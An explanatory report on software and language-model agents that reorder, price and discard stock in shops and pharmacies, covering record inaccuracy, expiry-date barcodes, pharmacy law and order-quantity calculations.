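# Monitoring and Safety of AI Agents That Manage Stock in Shops and Pharmacies

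## What stock agents do in shops and pharmacies

A stock agent is software that reads the stock data of a shop or pharmacy and then orders, prices, moves or removes goods, or proposes that a person do so. Computers have reordered stock for decades, but some stock agents now run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, and can read a supplier's email, work out a response and send it. Mistakes waste a shop's money and goods, and in a pharmacy they can leave a patient without a medicine or with an expired one.

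### One tub of yoghurt

Stock agents work in a repeating cycle, illustrated here with tubs of yoghurt. The figures are invented, but the steps are the usual ones. In the morning, the agent reads the *stock record*, the quantity on hand as calculated by software that adds deliveries and subtracts sales and write-offs. The record shows 90 tubs, though nobody has counted them. The agent then uses past sales to estimate demand at 40 tubs a day.

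The dairy's *lead time*, the delay between order and delivery, is two days. The target stock covers those two days plus one day in reserve, which at 40 tubs a day is 3 × 40 = 120 tubs. The shop has 90 tubs and needs 30 more, but the dairy sells them only in cases of twelve, so the agent orders 36.

By the time the van arrives, customers have bought 80 tubs and ten remain. The 36 new tubs belong to one *lot*, which means the dairy made them together and they share a lot number and an expiry date. The old tubs expire earlier, so they should go to the front of the shelf, a rule called *first expired, first out*. Some customers still reach to the back, and on the evening before the old lot expires, six of the ten are left. These are now *near-expiry stock*, which probably won't sell in time unless someone acts. The agent makes a *markdown*, or price cut, and four of them sell. It tells a member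 of staff to take the last two off the shelf, and the record drops by two.

If staff throw away two tubs and nobody records it, the system still counts them. These tubs are *phantom stock*, which exists in the record but not on the shelf, and they make the next order two tubs too small.

### Three kinds of system

Very different sorts of software can run this cycle, and salespeople tend to call all of it AI.

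The simplest stock agent is a fixed reorder rule. KESQ's *The rise of agentic AI in supply chains and what it means* (2026), an article built on material from a logistics firm, describes a system that reorders 500 units whenever stock falls below a set level, even as the supplier runs out. Such a rule acts on the stock record even when the record is wrong, and it keeps ordering seasonal products such as sun cream after the season ends. But each mistaken order is limited to 500 units of one product from one supplier, and anyone who reads the rule knows in advance what it will do.

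A forecasting or optimising program calculates the quantity instead, and that number is its only output. In 2018, the American warehouse chain Costco piloted a machine-learning model that predicted how much bakery stock 30 of its stores would need each day, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). A calculated quantity can be wrong in ways that a fixed 500 can't. If a shelf stands empty for a week, sales are zero, so a program that treats sales as demand estimates that there is none, orders less of the product, and keeps the shelf empty. If every store uses the same model, the same error can occur in all of them in the same week.

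A language-model agent gets a goal in words and a set of tools, which are functions of other programs that it can call to look up stock, place an order, change a price or send an email. In the KESQ article, an agent whose usual supplier runs out finds a new source and places the order itself. This ability to act on its own is the selling point, but it also creates new risks. The new source may be a bad one. The model may misread an email, call the wrong tool or rely on a fact it has made up, and then give a sensible-sounding reason for the order. A supplier can also persuade it to accept a bad deal, which can't happen with a forecasting program. If the agent calls a forecasting program as one of its tools, it is exposed to that program's mistakes as well as its own.

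A system's sophistication does not determine how much it is allowed to do alone. Many systems that follow fixed rules place orders without human review, while many language-model tools only answer questions.

### Flowr, a supermarket design

Flowr is a language-model design that covers most of the cycle in a large supermarket chain, and Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Flowr*, describe it in enough detail to follow. They built a prototype with a chain they don't name. It splits the work among six agents:

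| Agent | What it works from | What it passes on | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasting | Sales, loyalty-card data, holidays, promotions | A forecast for each product in each shop | A manager reviews the forecasts |
| Inventory monitoring | Live stock levels, forecasts, reorder thresholds | Signals that a product is low, overstocked or near expiry | Large anomalies go to the alert agent, and from there to the manager |
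| Procurement and ordering | Those signals, forecasts, supplier prices and lead times | Draft purchase orders | The manager approves orders, with doubtful items in a separate queue |
| Supplier coordination | Purchase orders | Confirmed orders and delivery times | Delays and price changes go to the alert agent |
| Distribution planning | Confirmed deliveries, stock in each shop, available trucks | A plan of what goes to which shop on which truck | The manager approves the plan before dispatch |
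| Exception and alert | All the other stages | Alerts ranked by urgency, each with a suggested fix | The manager decides |

The manager does all this through a chat window. Each agent uses several language models, which are versions of Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen with extra training on retail data. Each model gives its own answer, and another model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, compares the answers and writes the final one. Bandara and colleagues argue that this reduces the errors specific to any one model. That's plausible, though they don't test it, and comparing answers can't help when every model reads the same wrong stock record.

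Bandara and colleagues print the ordering agent's instructions. Under these instructions, the agent calculates the order quantity as in the yoghurt example: forecast demand, times lead time plus a safety buffer, minus current stock. It then adjusts for minimum order sizes and, "where applicable", for shelf life. It ranks suppliers by a score that gives 40% weight to delivery reliability, 35% to price and 25% to lead time. A product goes to a person for review if confidence in the forecast is below 0.70, if no supplier scores above 0.80 for reliability, or if demand has jumped more than 40% above its four-week average.

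A sample order from March 2026 shows how the agent applies the rules. The order covers eight products and totals $30,203, and the arithmetic is correct. The usual rice supplier had a reliability score of only 0.71, so the agent switched to one charging $7.10 a bag instead of $6.40 and marked the line for review. The switch adds $770 to the bill. The agent also marked the avocados for review, where a promotion had pushed demand 52% above average.

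The instructions tell the agent to respect shelf life, but the inputs they list include no shelf lives or expiry dates, only delivery windows for perishable categories. They also tell the agent to multiply a seven-day forecast by a number of days, without saying to convert it to a daily rate first. If the forecast is a weekly total, following this literally would overstate demand sevenfold. The model evidently didn't do this, or the managers who looked at its orders would have noticed, but ordinary code could do the calculation with no room for interpretation.

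It's also unclear when the manager's approval takes effect. In one passage, orders go to the supplier agent for transmission and to the manager for approval at the same time. In another, consequential actions, such as confirming a supplier order, require explicit human validation. Both could be true if the first message to the supplier is provisional, but a farmer who receives an order for 2,400 kg of tomatoes may well start picking before the manager approves it.

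Bandara and colleagues evaluated two of the six agents. Supply chain managers rated the purchase orders 4.7 out of 5 and the distribution plans 4.6, and the plans cut total vehicle distance by 16% compared with manual planning. The researchers don't say how many managers gave ratings or how many days of deliveries the 16% covers. The sample plan covers a single morning, with 185 km of driving against a manual baseline of 221 km. The order ratings measure how a purchase order looks to an experienced buyer before it goes out, but not whether the stock sold.

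The abstract claims that Flowr improves the match between supply and demand across stores, but the evaluation contains no figures for this, and the conclusion leaves stockouts, waste and procurement costs to future work. A shop would want these results before handing over its ordering.

### Who uses what in 2026

Most large retailers don't let agents do much of this. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* reports a May 2026 survey of 60 senior technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Ninety per cent of the retailers limited AI agents to looking things up, 5% let them act with a person's approval, and no company in any sector fully allowed autonomous action. The survey is small, and the 5% is probably one company, because the percentages for each industry are all multiples of five, as they would be with twenty firms per industry.

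The clearest case of a system that acts alone is, unexpectedly, in a pharmacy. In December 2025 Costco's chief executive, Ron Vachris, told investors that the company's pharmacy system compares drug prices across vendors and "autonomously and predictively reorders inventory", and that this had raised in-stock levels to more than 98%. The full remarks are in Constellation Research's *Costco approaching AI in ‘very Costco way’* (2025), and CFO Dive covered the same call. Costco was also bringing AI into inventory management for its petrol business.

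Costco's system may well not be a language-model agent. Vachris didn't say what is inside it, and comparing prices and predicting demand are typical jobs for an optimising program, though this one also has permission to place the order. Executives may not think of such a program as an "agent", which might explain how Costco fits with a survey in which nobody allows autonomy. Or Costco may not have been among the 60 surveyed.

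The 98% is Costco's own number, and PYMNTS's *Costco Trusts AI to Reorder Drugs. Most Retailers Won't* (2026) still repeated it in November 2026. Vachris gave no starting figure and no figure for expired or surplus drugs, though any pharmacy can raise its in-stock level by buying too much. According to Fortune (2026), he told an audience in May 2026 that Costco had displaced nobody and that employees who used to do the tasks had moved up to more "forward-thinking" work. This change gives them time to check the system if that is part of their new job.

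Elsewhere the systems mostly forecast. Macy's is moving an AI "forecast overlay" for replenishment from pilot to wider use, as Stroh reports in *Macy’s rolls out AI inventory replenishment tool* (2026). BJ's Wholesale Club uses AI to plan replenishment for stores with yearly revenue from $40 million to $200 million. TechTarget's *Vendors hawk everything AI; retailers take measured approach* quotes its chief executive as saying that this is very hard for a human planner and that "AI does it in 10 seconds". The quote is about speed and doesn't address the quality of the plan. In pharmacies, Amazon describes machine learning that forecasts which medicines each of its locations will need, while a pharmacist still reviews every prescription.

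Walmart is harder to classify. *How Walmart uses AI to limit weather disruptions in its supply chain* (Garland, 2026) reports that the company uses technology to decide how to reroute or position stock before severe weather. Walmart itself describes agents that handle everything "from deciding where inventory lives to coordinating delivery", but it gives no results for ordering and doesn't say which decisions need a person's approval.

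*AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (Modern Retail, 2026) describes the closest examples to language-model agents with real authority, though they concern prices and contracts more than stock. Duvo.ai, whose clients include the British health-food chain Holland & Barrett, sells software that reads suppliers' emails about price changes, estimates what each product should cost, and writes back to accept or refuse. If a supplier gets angry or rejects too many offers, a person takes over. "You cannot expect this to be fully autonomous," Duvo.ai's chief executive said. Walmart's in-house assistant, Wally, has an advisory role, doing data entry and analysis for the company's buyers. Walmart also uses a negotiation agent from Pactum, which has extended payment terms across thousands of suppliers, according to Pactum's website. Another vendor, Crisp, says its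 platform helps grocers work out weekly orders of fresh produce, but it declined to name the retailers.

Vendors talk about agents more than shops do. At the retail industry's big trade show in early 2026, TechTarget noticed that exhibitors predicted masses of agents while attendees said little about them. In *Are grocers making smart investments in back-end AI?* (Wells, 2026), experts advised grocers to fix immediate problems now while "laying the rails" for agentic operations, which suggests that those operations haven't started yet. McKinsey's *Rewiring retail in Europe*, which surveyed 36 retail executives in March 2026, found that 11% were concentrating their AI investment on supply chain and logistics, against 44% on marketing.

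None of this reporting names a large retailer that lets a language model place stock orders without approval. It also has no independent figures on how any of these systems has affected stockouts, waste or expired goods, because all its information on results comes from the companies that run or sell the software.

### What is different in a pharmacy

A patient often can't replace an out-of-stock medicine the way a shopper replaces one yoghurt with another, because a substitute may need a new prescription or may not exist. PYMNTS describes the cost to the pharmacy as a lost prescription, but the patient may also miss a dose.

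During the shortage of Adderall and other drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that began in 2022, one pharmacist turned away patients he didn't know to keep his stock for regular customers, as Pattathil recounts in *AI can elevate independents’ inventory management*. Pattathil, who runs a company that sells inventory software, concludes that small pharmacies, many of which still use spreadsheets, need better tools. They may, but better forecasts can't increase the supply of tablets during a national shortage. The pharmacist had to decide who should go without, and an agent that only tries to keep shelves full has no basis for deciding that.

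Pharmacies also handle expiry differently from shops. A shop can cut the price of yoghurt on its last day, but a pharmacy must not supply expired medicine, and a lower price doesn't make more people need a heart drug. Pharmacies therefore mostly skip the markdown step. The remaining options are to use the stock sooner, send it to a branch that needs it, return it to the supplier, or put it in *quarantine*, where nobody can dispense it until someone decides what to do with it.

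The law also restricts who may order and hold some drugs, including strong opioids and stimulants such as Adderall, and requires records of where they go. A shop can treat a missing tub of yoghurt as shrinkage, but a missing box of opioids may be a theft, and an agent that corrects the stock record to match the shelf without reporting the discrepancy could erase the evidence. An agent that finds new suppliers by itself also looks much less attractive in a pharmacy, which has to know that its sources are legitimate.

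Bandara and colleagues call Flowr "domain-independent", but they tested its ordering on fresh produce, groceries and household goods. The basic calculation would carry over to medicines, but the supplier score would need rethinking because it weighs reliability, price and speed the same way for every product and has no term for the harm of running out. The review rule sends a product to a manager's queue when demand jumps by 40%. That is sensible for avocados on promotion, but in the first week of a bad flu season it would delay orders for antivirals until a manager reviewed them.

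## Stock counts and expiry dates: how the records go wrong

A stock agent works from the stock record and never sees the shelf. When researchers compare stock records with physical counts, they usually find that a large share are wrong, often more than half.

### How counts drift

In the classic study, DeHoratius and Raman's *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2008), 65% of nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one American retailer were wrong. Recorded counts were off by an average of five units per product, or 35% of the average quantity on the shelf. Differences between stores accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in errors, so a few careless store managers can't explain the problem. Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4%, and the rest lay among individual products.

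A newer audit found almost the same error rate in groceries. In *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025) checked about 140,000 stock records, covering some 24,000 products in 11 stores of a British supermarket chain, against an outside firm's counts. Only 35.3% of the records were exactly right, while 39.4% were too high and 25.3% were too low. Most errors were small, with a median of three units where the record was too high and four where it was too low. The two largest errors, 873 and 1,384 units, look more like data-entry mistakes than shoplifting.

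Some trades do better. Rekik and colleagues cite an American clothing retailer where about 80% of records were right over several counts.

Retailers' own accuracy figures can look much better than these, partly because they use looser definitions. ECR Retail Loss, an industry research group, accepts only an exact match, but its page *Inventory Accuracy* notes that some organisations allow a gap of two units either way, or measure the error in money. In the British data, allowing a gap of five units would raise accuracy from 35% to 77%, and allowing ten would raise it to 90%. Adding up the errors would make the chain look even better, because surpluses cancel shortages and the average error was only about two-thirds of a unit per product. The group warned in February 2026 that "95% accurate" can mean almost anything (Western Grocer, 2026). Anyone connecting an agent to a stock record should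 ask for the exact-match figure.

The errors come from ordinary events. A thief takes a jar, and the record is now one too high. A supplier bills for 36 tubs and delivers 35, and if nobody counts them on arrival, the record is again one too high. A customer returns an unopened packet, a member of staff puts it back on the shelf without scanning it, and the record is one too low. A cashier with one strawberry yoghurt and one peach scans the strawberry twice, which makes the strawberry record one too low and the peach record one too high. *How Do Inventory Records Become Inaccurate?*, from Datascan, a firm that sells stock counts, describes the same two errors when someone types a wrong product code.

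Theft and other losses seem to cause more errors in stock records than mistakes at the till. Rekik and colleagues cite a study of five stores in which losses from the shelf and back room were the main source of error. The study also found that full-time staff reduced errors, while part-time staff didn't.

The British audit also shows which products tend to have less accurate stock records. A product with 1% more stock had, on average, a 0.52% larger error, and frequent restocking made errors slightly larger too. Errors for perishable goods were about 6% larger than for other goods, after adjusting for stock level, sales and price. This difference is modest, but wrong counts lead to waste most quickly when goods are perishable.

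Correcting records can introduce errors too. A 1960 study of an American government supply facility, also cited by Rekik and colleagues, attributed about 80% of discrepancies to the procedures meant to correct them. The figure is old and comes from one facility, but an agent with permission to edit the stock record could make such errors much faster than a clerk.

None of these audits covers pharmacies. Rekik and colleagues expect warehouses to differ from shops because customers don't handle the goods, and the same should be true of the shelves behind a pharmacy counter. But pharmacies also lose count in ways of their own, when they split packs, count out loose tablets, or return uncollected prescriptions to the shelf. The retail error rates show what to look for in a pharmacy, but measuring a pharmacy's own error rate requires counting its stock.

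### The phantom-stock trap

Orders can stop altogether when the recorded count is too high, while a count that is too low leads to surplus stock, which someone will eventually notice.

Suppose the record shows 12 jars of mustard, the shelf holds none, and the agent reorders when the record falls to 10. Customers can't buy mustard, so the record stays at 12 and the agent never orders more. The agent is following its rule correctly, but the shelf stays empty until a person intervenes. Researchers call this *inventory freezing*.

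The size of the error determines whether the order is late or the product freezes. If the reorder point is *r* and the record is *e* units too high, the agent orders when *r − e* units are left. With a reorder point of 10 jars and an error of 4, it orders when six jars are left, which is late but may still be in time. With an error of 12, stock would have to fall to minus two jars before the agent ordered, so no order goes out.

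Other agents top up stock to a target every day, as in the yoghurt example. With a target of 30 and 12 phantom jars, the agent keeps ordering, but the shelf never holds more than 18. If the agent also treats the lost sales as low demand, it lowers the target, and once the target reaches 12, it also stops ordering.

A stock count ends the freeze, but counts are rare. The British stores went an average of about 150 days between counts, so a product that froze halfway through that period could stay frozen for 75 days. Staff can also notice the empty space on the shelf, and an agent could ask someone to check the shelf when a popular product suddenly stops selling.

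Rekik and colleagues measured how a stock count affected sales by comparing two similar convenience stores. About six months after both had done a count, only one counted again. Over the next two months, its sales were about 11% higher than the comparison implied they would have been without the second count. The whole gain came from products whose recorded stock had been too high.

The 11% comes from a single pair of stores, which the chain's own staff helped choose. The counting firm also tidied the store and moved misplaced goods back to their shelves, which can raise sales by itself. But tidying alone should have helped other products too, so the pattern across products is better evidence for the trap than the 11% is. ECR Community's *Inventory Inaccuracy in Retailing* reports sales growth of 4–8% after corrections, while DeHoratius and Raman used a simulation to estimate the loss from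 frozen products at about 1%, which they treated as a minimum.

Counting everything more often is expensive, so researchers are trying to predict which records are wrong. Cardiff University (2026) reports that a model built on more than 1.3 million audit observations from six grocers identifies errors correctly about nine times out of ten. If this means that nine in ten of the records it flags are wrong, the model should be compared with picking records at random, which would have found errors more than six times out of ten in the British stores.

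### How an expiry date gets into the system

Every product has a stock count, but its expiry date may never enter the system, because the ordinary striped barcode on a supermarket product usually holds only the product number. The till therefore can't distinguish between two tubs of the same product with different dates.

Packs of prescription medicine usually carry a GS1 DataMatrix code, a small square barcode that can hold much more. GS1 is the organisation that sets barcode standards. Each field starts with a short prefix that tells the scanner what follows:

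| Prefix | Field | Format | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | Product number | 14 digits | 09501101530003 |
| 17 | Expiry date | Year, month and day, two digits each | 270228 |
| 10 | Lot number | Up to 20 characters | K4471 |
| 21 | Serial number | Up to 20 characters | 83Z0192 |

In this example, the pack expires on 28 February 2027. Another pack from the same lot would have the same first three fields but a different serial number.

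The prefix before a date identifies what kind of date it is. In the field list from GS1 (2025), the production date has prefix 11, best-before 15, sell-by 16 and expiry 17, and all four use the same six-digit format. If a program stores the digits without the prefix, the agent can't determine whether 270228 is the day the product becomes illegal to sell, the day its quality starts to decline, or the day it was made.

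A lot number also doesn't identify a batch by itself, because two manufacturers can both have a lot called K4471. GS1's *General Specifications Change Notification* (2021) allows a lot number to be a shift number, a machine number or a time of day, and requires software to process it together with the product number.

Some date codes use "00" in place of the day. GS1's rule is to read this as the last day of the month, so 160200 means 29 February 2016. Ordinary software often doesn't follow this rule. A spreadsheet's date function, given day zero of December 2024, returns 30 November, so the product appears to expire a month early. GS1 UK's *Change of date format for regulated healthcare products* (2024) warns that different systems could read such a date as 1 December, 31 December or any day between, which could lead patients to use expired products or staff to throw away good ones.

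GS1 therefore barred "00" for regulated healthcare products from 1 January 2025, but the ban doesn't cover food. Medicines can last for several years, so packs with older codes will remain on pharmacy shelves for some time.

Even a complete date in the barcode can disagree with the printed one. A Lääkevarmennus notice headed *Important* gives an example from Finland's medicines verification system, a database that pharmacies use to check each pack before they hand it over. The barcode and the database give an expiry date of 2 November 2024, but the box reads only "Nov 2024", which people take to mean 30 November. The pharmacy can't dispense the pack after 2 November, but a patient who received it in October may keep taking the expired medicine until 30 November.

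Lääkevarmennus asks manufacturers to avoid the problem by choosing the last day of a month, in this case 31 October, so that nobody gains extra days. In its notice, it also accepts 241000 as the barcode date, a format GS1 has barred for new healthcare codes since 2025. Until all manufacturers follow one rule, an agent should keep both dates, use the earlier one and report the difference.

When the expiry date isn't in a barcode, someone has to type it in or photograph it. A person who types 03/04/27 may mean 3 April or 4 March, depending on the country. GS1 UK notes that its year-month-day format applies only inside the barcode, while the printed date follows local rules. Cameras have trouble reading faint dots on shiny, curved packaging, where a 3 looks like an 8. A camera pointed at a shelf also can't read the packs behind the front row.

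A language model that reads an expiry date from a photograph may also fill in an unreadable digit with a plausible one. Ordinary software can catch some of these mistakes with a *hard check*, a rule in separate software that the agent can't override. If fresh milk lasts two weeks at most, the check should reject a date three months away. But a misread that moves the date by three days will pass, even though milk can spoil in that time.

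### One bin, two lots

Many systems can store only one expiry date per product or storage bin. In the yoghurt example, ten old tubs were left when 36 new ones arrived. Suppose the old tubs expire on 14 June and the new ones on 28 June.

A single expiry date cannot be right for both lots. If the new delivery's date overwrites the stored one, the agent treats all 46 tubs as good until 28 June. It doesn't mark down the old ones, and some pass their date on the shelf. If the system keeps the earlier date instead, the agent treats all 46 tubs as expiring on 14 June. It may then mark down the 36 tubs that have two more weeks, or tell staff to throw them away.

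Storing both expiry dates helps only until the first sale. Suppose customers buy 20 tubs and the till reads only the product number. The record correctly shows 26 tubs left, but the number about to expire could be anything from zero, if every customer took from the front, to ten, if they all reached to the back. Someone has to check the shelf unless the till can read a barcode that includes the lot number.

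A pharmacy can keep more accurate records because staff can scan the DataMatrix code on each pack as they dispense it, and the system can subtract the pack from the right lot. This works only if they scan every pack. If a technician takes three boxes from different lots and scans one of them three times, the total will be correct but the count for each lot will be wrong.

### What the dates mean in law

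An agent also has to know what a date forbids. The broad rules are:

| | Food: "use by" | Food: "best before" | Medicine: expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The law treats the food as unsafe after this date, so shops can't sell it | A promise about quality; shops can generally still sell the food if it is safe | Pharmacies must not supply it, and the verification system blocks the pack |
| UK | As in the EU | As in the EU | Pharmacies must not supply it, but no national system checks each pack |
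| US | No general federal rule; states differ | Usually about quality; states differ | State pharmacy rules generally forbid dispensing it |

EU Regulation 1169/2011, which the UK kept after Brexit, reserves "use by" dates for highly perishable foods that could soon become dangerous, such as fresh chicken. In 2021, a Birmingham court fined Tesco £7.56 million after inspectors found food on sale past its use-by date in three of its stores.

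Infant formula is the only food that US federal law requires to carry a date. On other foods, the manufacturer usually chooses the date and the wording, so "use by" on an American packet often describes quality. Since July 2026, California has required standard wording, with "BEST if Used by" for quality and "USE by" for safety, and has banned "sell by" dates aimed at shoppers. An agent that relies on the label's wording without accounting for the country or state may sell food it should remove or throw away food it could sell.

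A medicine's printed expiry date applies only to an unopened pack in proper storage. When someone opens, repackages or mixes the medicine, a *beyond-use date* replaces it, and is often much earlier. A vial of insulin may have a printed date two years away, but for many insulin products the patient or nurse must discard the vial 28 days after first use.

In the US, standards from the United States Pharmacopeia limit the beyond-use dates that pharmacies can give to medicines they mix themselves, and state regulators commonly enforce those limits. In the EU and UK, the manufacturer's approved product information often gives a period of use after opening. Either way, the barcode can't include the date, because nobody knows it when the factory prints the box. Two vials from the same lot may reach their discard dates on different days, so the system needs a separate entry for each opened vial.

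### Dates and statuses that change after printing

Regulators sometimes extend the expiry dates of medicine that has already left the factory. In August 2018, there was a shortage of EpiPens, the injectors that people with severe allergies carry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended the expiry dates of particular lots by four months, based on evidence that those injectors would still work.

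When the expiry dates of some EpiPen lots were extended, the barcode and the print on the box still showed the old date. A pharmacy agent that relied on the scan would have quarantined usable injectors during a shortage, while one that applied the extension to every EpiPen would have left expired ones in stock. The system has to store the extension against both the product number and the lot number, along with the printed date and who issued the change. A language-model agent that reads email shouldn't accept an extension from a message alone, because a supplier with old stock to clear has a reason to send a false one.

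A recall makes a pack unusable even if it hasn't expired. Most recalls cover particular lots. If the system records which packs belong to those lots, the pharmacy can quarantine them and continue dispensing the rest. If it records only that the bin holds 46 packs, staff have to check every pack by hand or quarantine the whole bin. In a shortage, quarantining the whole bin could leave patients without a drug even though some of the packs were safe to dispense. Grocers face the same choice with recalled food.

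The National Drug Code on American medicines identifies the company, the drug and the package. According to Mondaq's *NDSee You In 2033*, the code will go from 10 digits to 12 in March 2033, and both forms can appear on packs during a three-year transition. The current codes come in three layouts, with hyphens in different places. An agent that compares a recall notice with its records as plain text could miss a recalled product because someone left out a zero.

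### What American pharmacies get from the tracing law

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires companies to trace prescription drugs from manufacturer to pharmacy, but this does not fully solve the lot problem. Congress wrote the law mainly to keep counterfeit, stolen and contaminated drugs out of the supply chain, and it is of limited help with expiry dates.

The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Pharmaceutical Distribution Supply Chain* (2014) separate the data on the pack from the data that come with the sale. The pack carries a *product identifier*, with the drug code, serial number, lot number and expiry date, in print and machine-readable form. The seller provides *transaction information*, which lists the drug, its strength, the number of containers and the lot number, but not the expiry date.

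A pharmacy's records may even lack the lot number. Under the original tracing rules in the U.S. Code, a wholesaler that bought a drug directly from its manufacturer can omit it, and the pharmacy must keep lot data only "if provided". In a recall, the pharmacy normally has two business days to answer an official request for its transaction records, but it doesn't have to supply a lot number it never received. Under these rules, a pharmacy therefore has to scan or read the packs to know reliably which lots it holds and when they expire.

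The newer requirements go further by making companies exchange data electronically for each package. Freyr's *DSCSA final compliance deadline for small dispensers* lists the serial number, lot and expiry date among these data. A pharmacy that receives such a file could load every date into its stock system before anyone opens the delivery.

FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* moves the deadline for small pharmacies to meet these requirements from 27 November 2026 to 27 November 2027, while the agency studies whether they can manage the change. The extra year covers pharmacies whose owner has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians as of 27 November 2026. According to Mondaq's *FDA Extends DSCSA Exemption For Small Pharmacies Through November 27, 2027*, the count covers the whole company, so a chain of small branches may not qualify.

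The exemption is automatic, and it also lets suppliers keep using their current methods with these pharmacies. An agent in a small pharmacy therefore can't rely on every delivery coming with a complete electronic file. The older duties still apply, including buying only from authorised suppliers and handling only products with an identifier. ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* cites a warning letter that the FDA sent to Pure Indulgence Aesthetics on 1 April, partly over products without an identifier.

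Even a complete electronic file shows what the pharmacy bought, not what it has left. Dispensing to a patient doesn't change the tracing data, because the law doesn't count it as a transaction. The law also exempts transfers within a company, so it doesn't require a record of a lot's new location when a chain's agent moves short-dated tablets from one branch to another. Unless the chain keeps that record itself, staff may search the wrong branch in a later recall.

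## Deciding how much to order when stock can expire

Even an agent with a perfect stock record has to order before demand is known, so it must weigh the cost of running out against the cost of leftover stock.

### The critical ratio

For example, a shop might sell sandwiches that last one day. It loses 3 in profit for each sandwich it is short, and 2, the price it paid the supplier, for each one left over. Demand averages 100 a day with a standard deviation of 20, so customers want between 80 and 120 sandwiches on about two days in three.

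Should the agent add one more sandwich to its order? If demand turns out higher than the order, the extra sandwich sells and saves 3. Otherwise it goes in the bin and costs 2. Let *F* be the probability that the order covers all demand. The extra sandwich is worth buying as long as

3 × (1 − *F*) > 2 × *F*

*F* rises as the order grows, and the agent should stop when the two sides are equal. At that point

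*F* = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + excess cost)

This fraction is the *critical ratio*. For the sandwiches it is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60, so the order should cover demand on 60% of days. If demand follows a bell curve, that order is 0.25 standard deviations above average demand, or 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 105 sandwiches.

A medicine might have the same demand and excess cost but a shortage cost of 50, because a patient may miss a dose. The ratio is then 50 ÷ 52 = 0.96. That point lies 1.77 standard deviations above the average, so the order is 100 + 1.77 × 20, or about 135.

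| | Shortage cost 3 | Shortage cost 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical ratio | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Order | 105 | 135 |
| Periods with a shortage | 40% | 4% |
| Average units short per period | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Average units left over per period | 10.8 | 35.7 |
| Share of the order left over | 10% | 26% |

If the leftovers expire, a quarter of the second order goes to waste, but it is still the right order given those costs. A manager who finds this too wasteful has to accept more shortages or show that the costs are wrong. Ordering too little is easier to miss. An agent that only maximises profit will use the pharmacy's lost margin as the shortage cost. If that margin is 3, the agent orders 105 and runs out two days in five, but its profit figures look fine.

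Nobody knows exactly what a missed dose costs, but a rough figure is often enough. Raising the shortage cost tenfold, from 50 to 500, raises the order only from 135 to about 153. Any safety buffer implies a ratio of shortage cost to surplus cost, even if no shortage cost is specified. A buffer of 20 units on this demand covers 84% of periods, which is the right choice only if a shortage costs about five times as much as a surplus.

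### Ordering up to a target

Most goods last longer than a day, so today's leftovers reduce tomorrow's order. The agent in the yoghurt example followed an *order-up-to policy*, which tops up stock on hand plus stock on order to a target. With a lead time of *L* days, the target has to cover *L* + 1 days, because today's order must last until tomorrow's arrives:

target = average daily demand × (*L* + 1) + *z* × standard deviation × √(*L* + 1)

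order = target − stock on hand − stock on order

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the critical ratio, 0.25 for the sandwiches and 1.77 for the medicine. The buffer grows with the square root of the number of days because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. With a lead time of four days, the target is about 511 for a product with the sandwiches' costs and 579 for the medicine. The agent subtracts stock on order because otherwise it would reorder the same goods every morning until they arrived.

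This calculation treats all units alike, whether they expire tomorrow or next year. *Classical and Deep Reinforcement Learning Inventory Control Policies for Pharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Stranieri, Kouki and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best order depends on how much stock there is of each age. Computing it exactly is impractical for a drug with a 12-month lead time and a 12-month shelf life, because there are too many combinations of ages to check, so companies use approximations.

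One approximation, which Stranieri and colleagues attribute to planners at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, subtracts the units that will probably expire before the delivery arrives:

order = target − (stock on hand + stock on order − expected expiries)

Suppose a shop sells 10 cartons of juice a day, and an order placed this morning arrives on the morning of day four. The target is 60 cartons, which is 40 for the four days plus a buffer of 20. The shelf holds 50 and nothing is on order, so under the plain rule the shop orders 10. But 35 of the 50 expire at the end of day two. Customers will buy about 20 by then, which leaves 15 to throw away. Under the adjusted rule, the shop orders 60 − (50 − 15) = 25.

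To get the 15, the agent takes each day before the delivery, adds up the cartons that expire by the end of that day, and subtracts expected sales up to then. Day one gives −10, day two gives 35 − 20 = 15, and day three gives 35 − 30 = 5. The agent uses the largest result, or zero if all are negative, because the shop can't sell cartons on day three that expired on day two. When the delivery arrives, the shop has 30 cartons, enough for the day plus the buffer, instead of the 15 it would have had under the plain rule.

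The estimate assumes that customers take the oldest carton first. If they take the freshest first, they buy all 15 fresh cartons and only five old ones by the end of day two, so 30 cartons expire instead of 15 and the shelf is empty on day three. The stock record on the first morning is the same in both cases. A pharmacy can get closer to oldest-first sales because its staff choose which pack to hand over.

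The adjustment also doesn't reduce waste. The 15 cartons still go in the bin, and the agent now buys replacements. If the target is too high for the product's shelf life, the agent will keep replacing what it throws away.

### The Bristol Myers Squibb comparison

Stranieri and colleagues compared three ordering policies with a company's planners. A senior supply chain manager helped the researchers model a real drug that takes 12 months to arrive and lasts 12 months after that. The factory ships it in batches of 20, and production problems destroy up to 10% of each order. Holding a unit costs 1 a month, an expired unit costs 3, and a lost sale costs 100 in the basic case. The researchers ran 2,000 simulations of the drug's 20 years on the market, during which demand grows, peaks and declines.

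The first policy is the order-up-to rule, with a target that follows the demand forecast. The second, the *projected inventory level* policy, simulates the coming year to estimate how much stock will remain when the order arrives, accounting for expiries and lost sales. It then orders enough to reach a target at that point. The third is a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error over many simulated runs. None of the three uses a language model.

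The table gives average total cost and its standard deviation across simulations, with production losses of up to 10%:

| Policy | A lost sale costs 100 | A lost sale costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to | 22,588 ± 3,349 | 37,415 ± 10,711 |
| Projected inventory level | 26,349 ± 3,852 | 44,803 ± 27,323 |
| Reinforcement learning | 18,608 ± 2,838 | 37,061 ± 33,831 |
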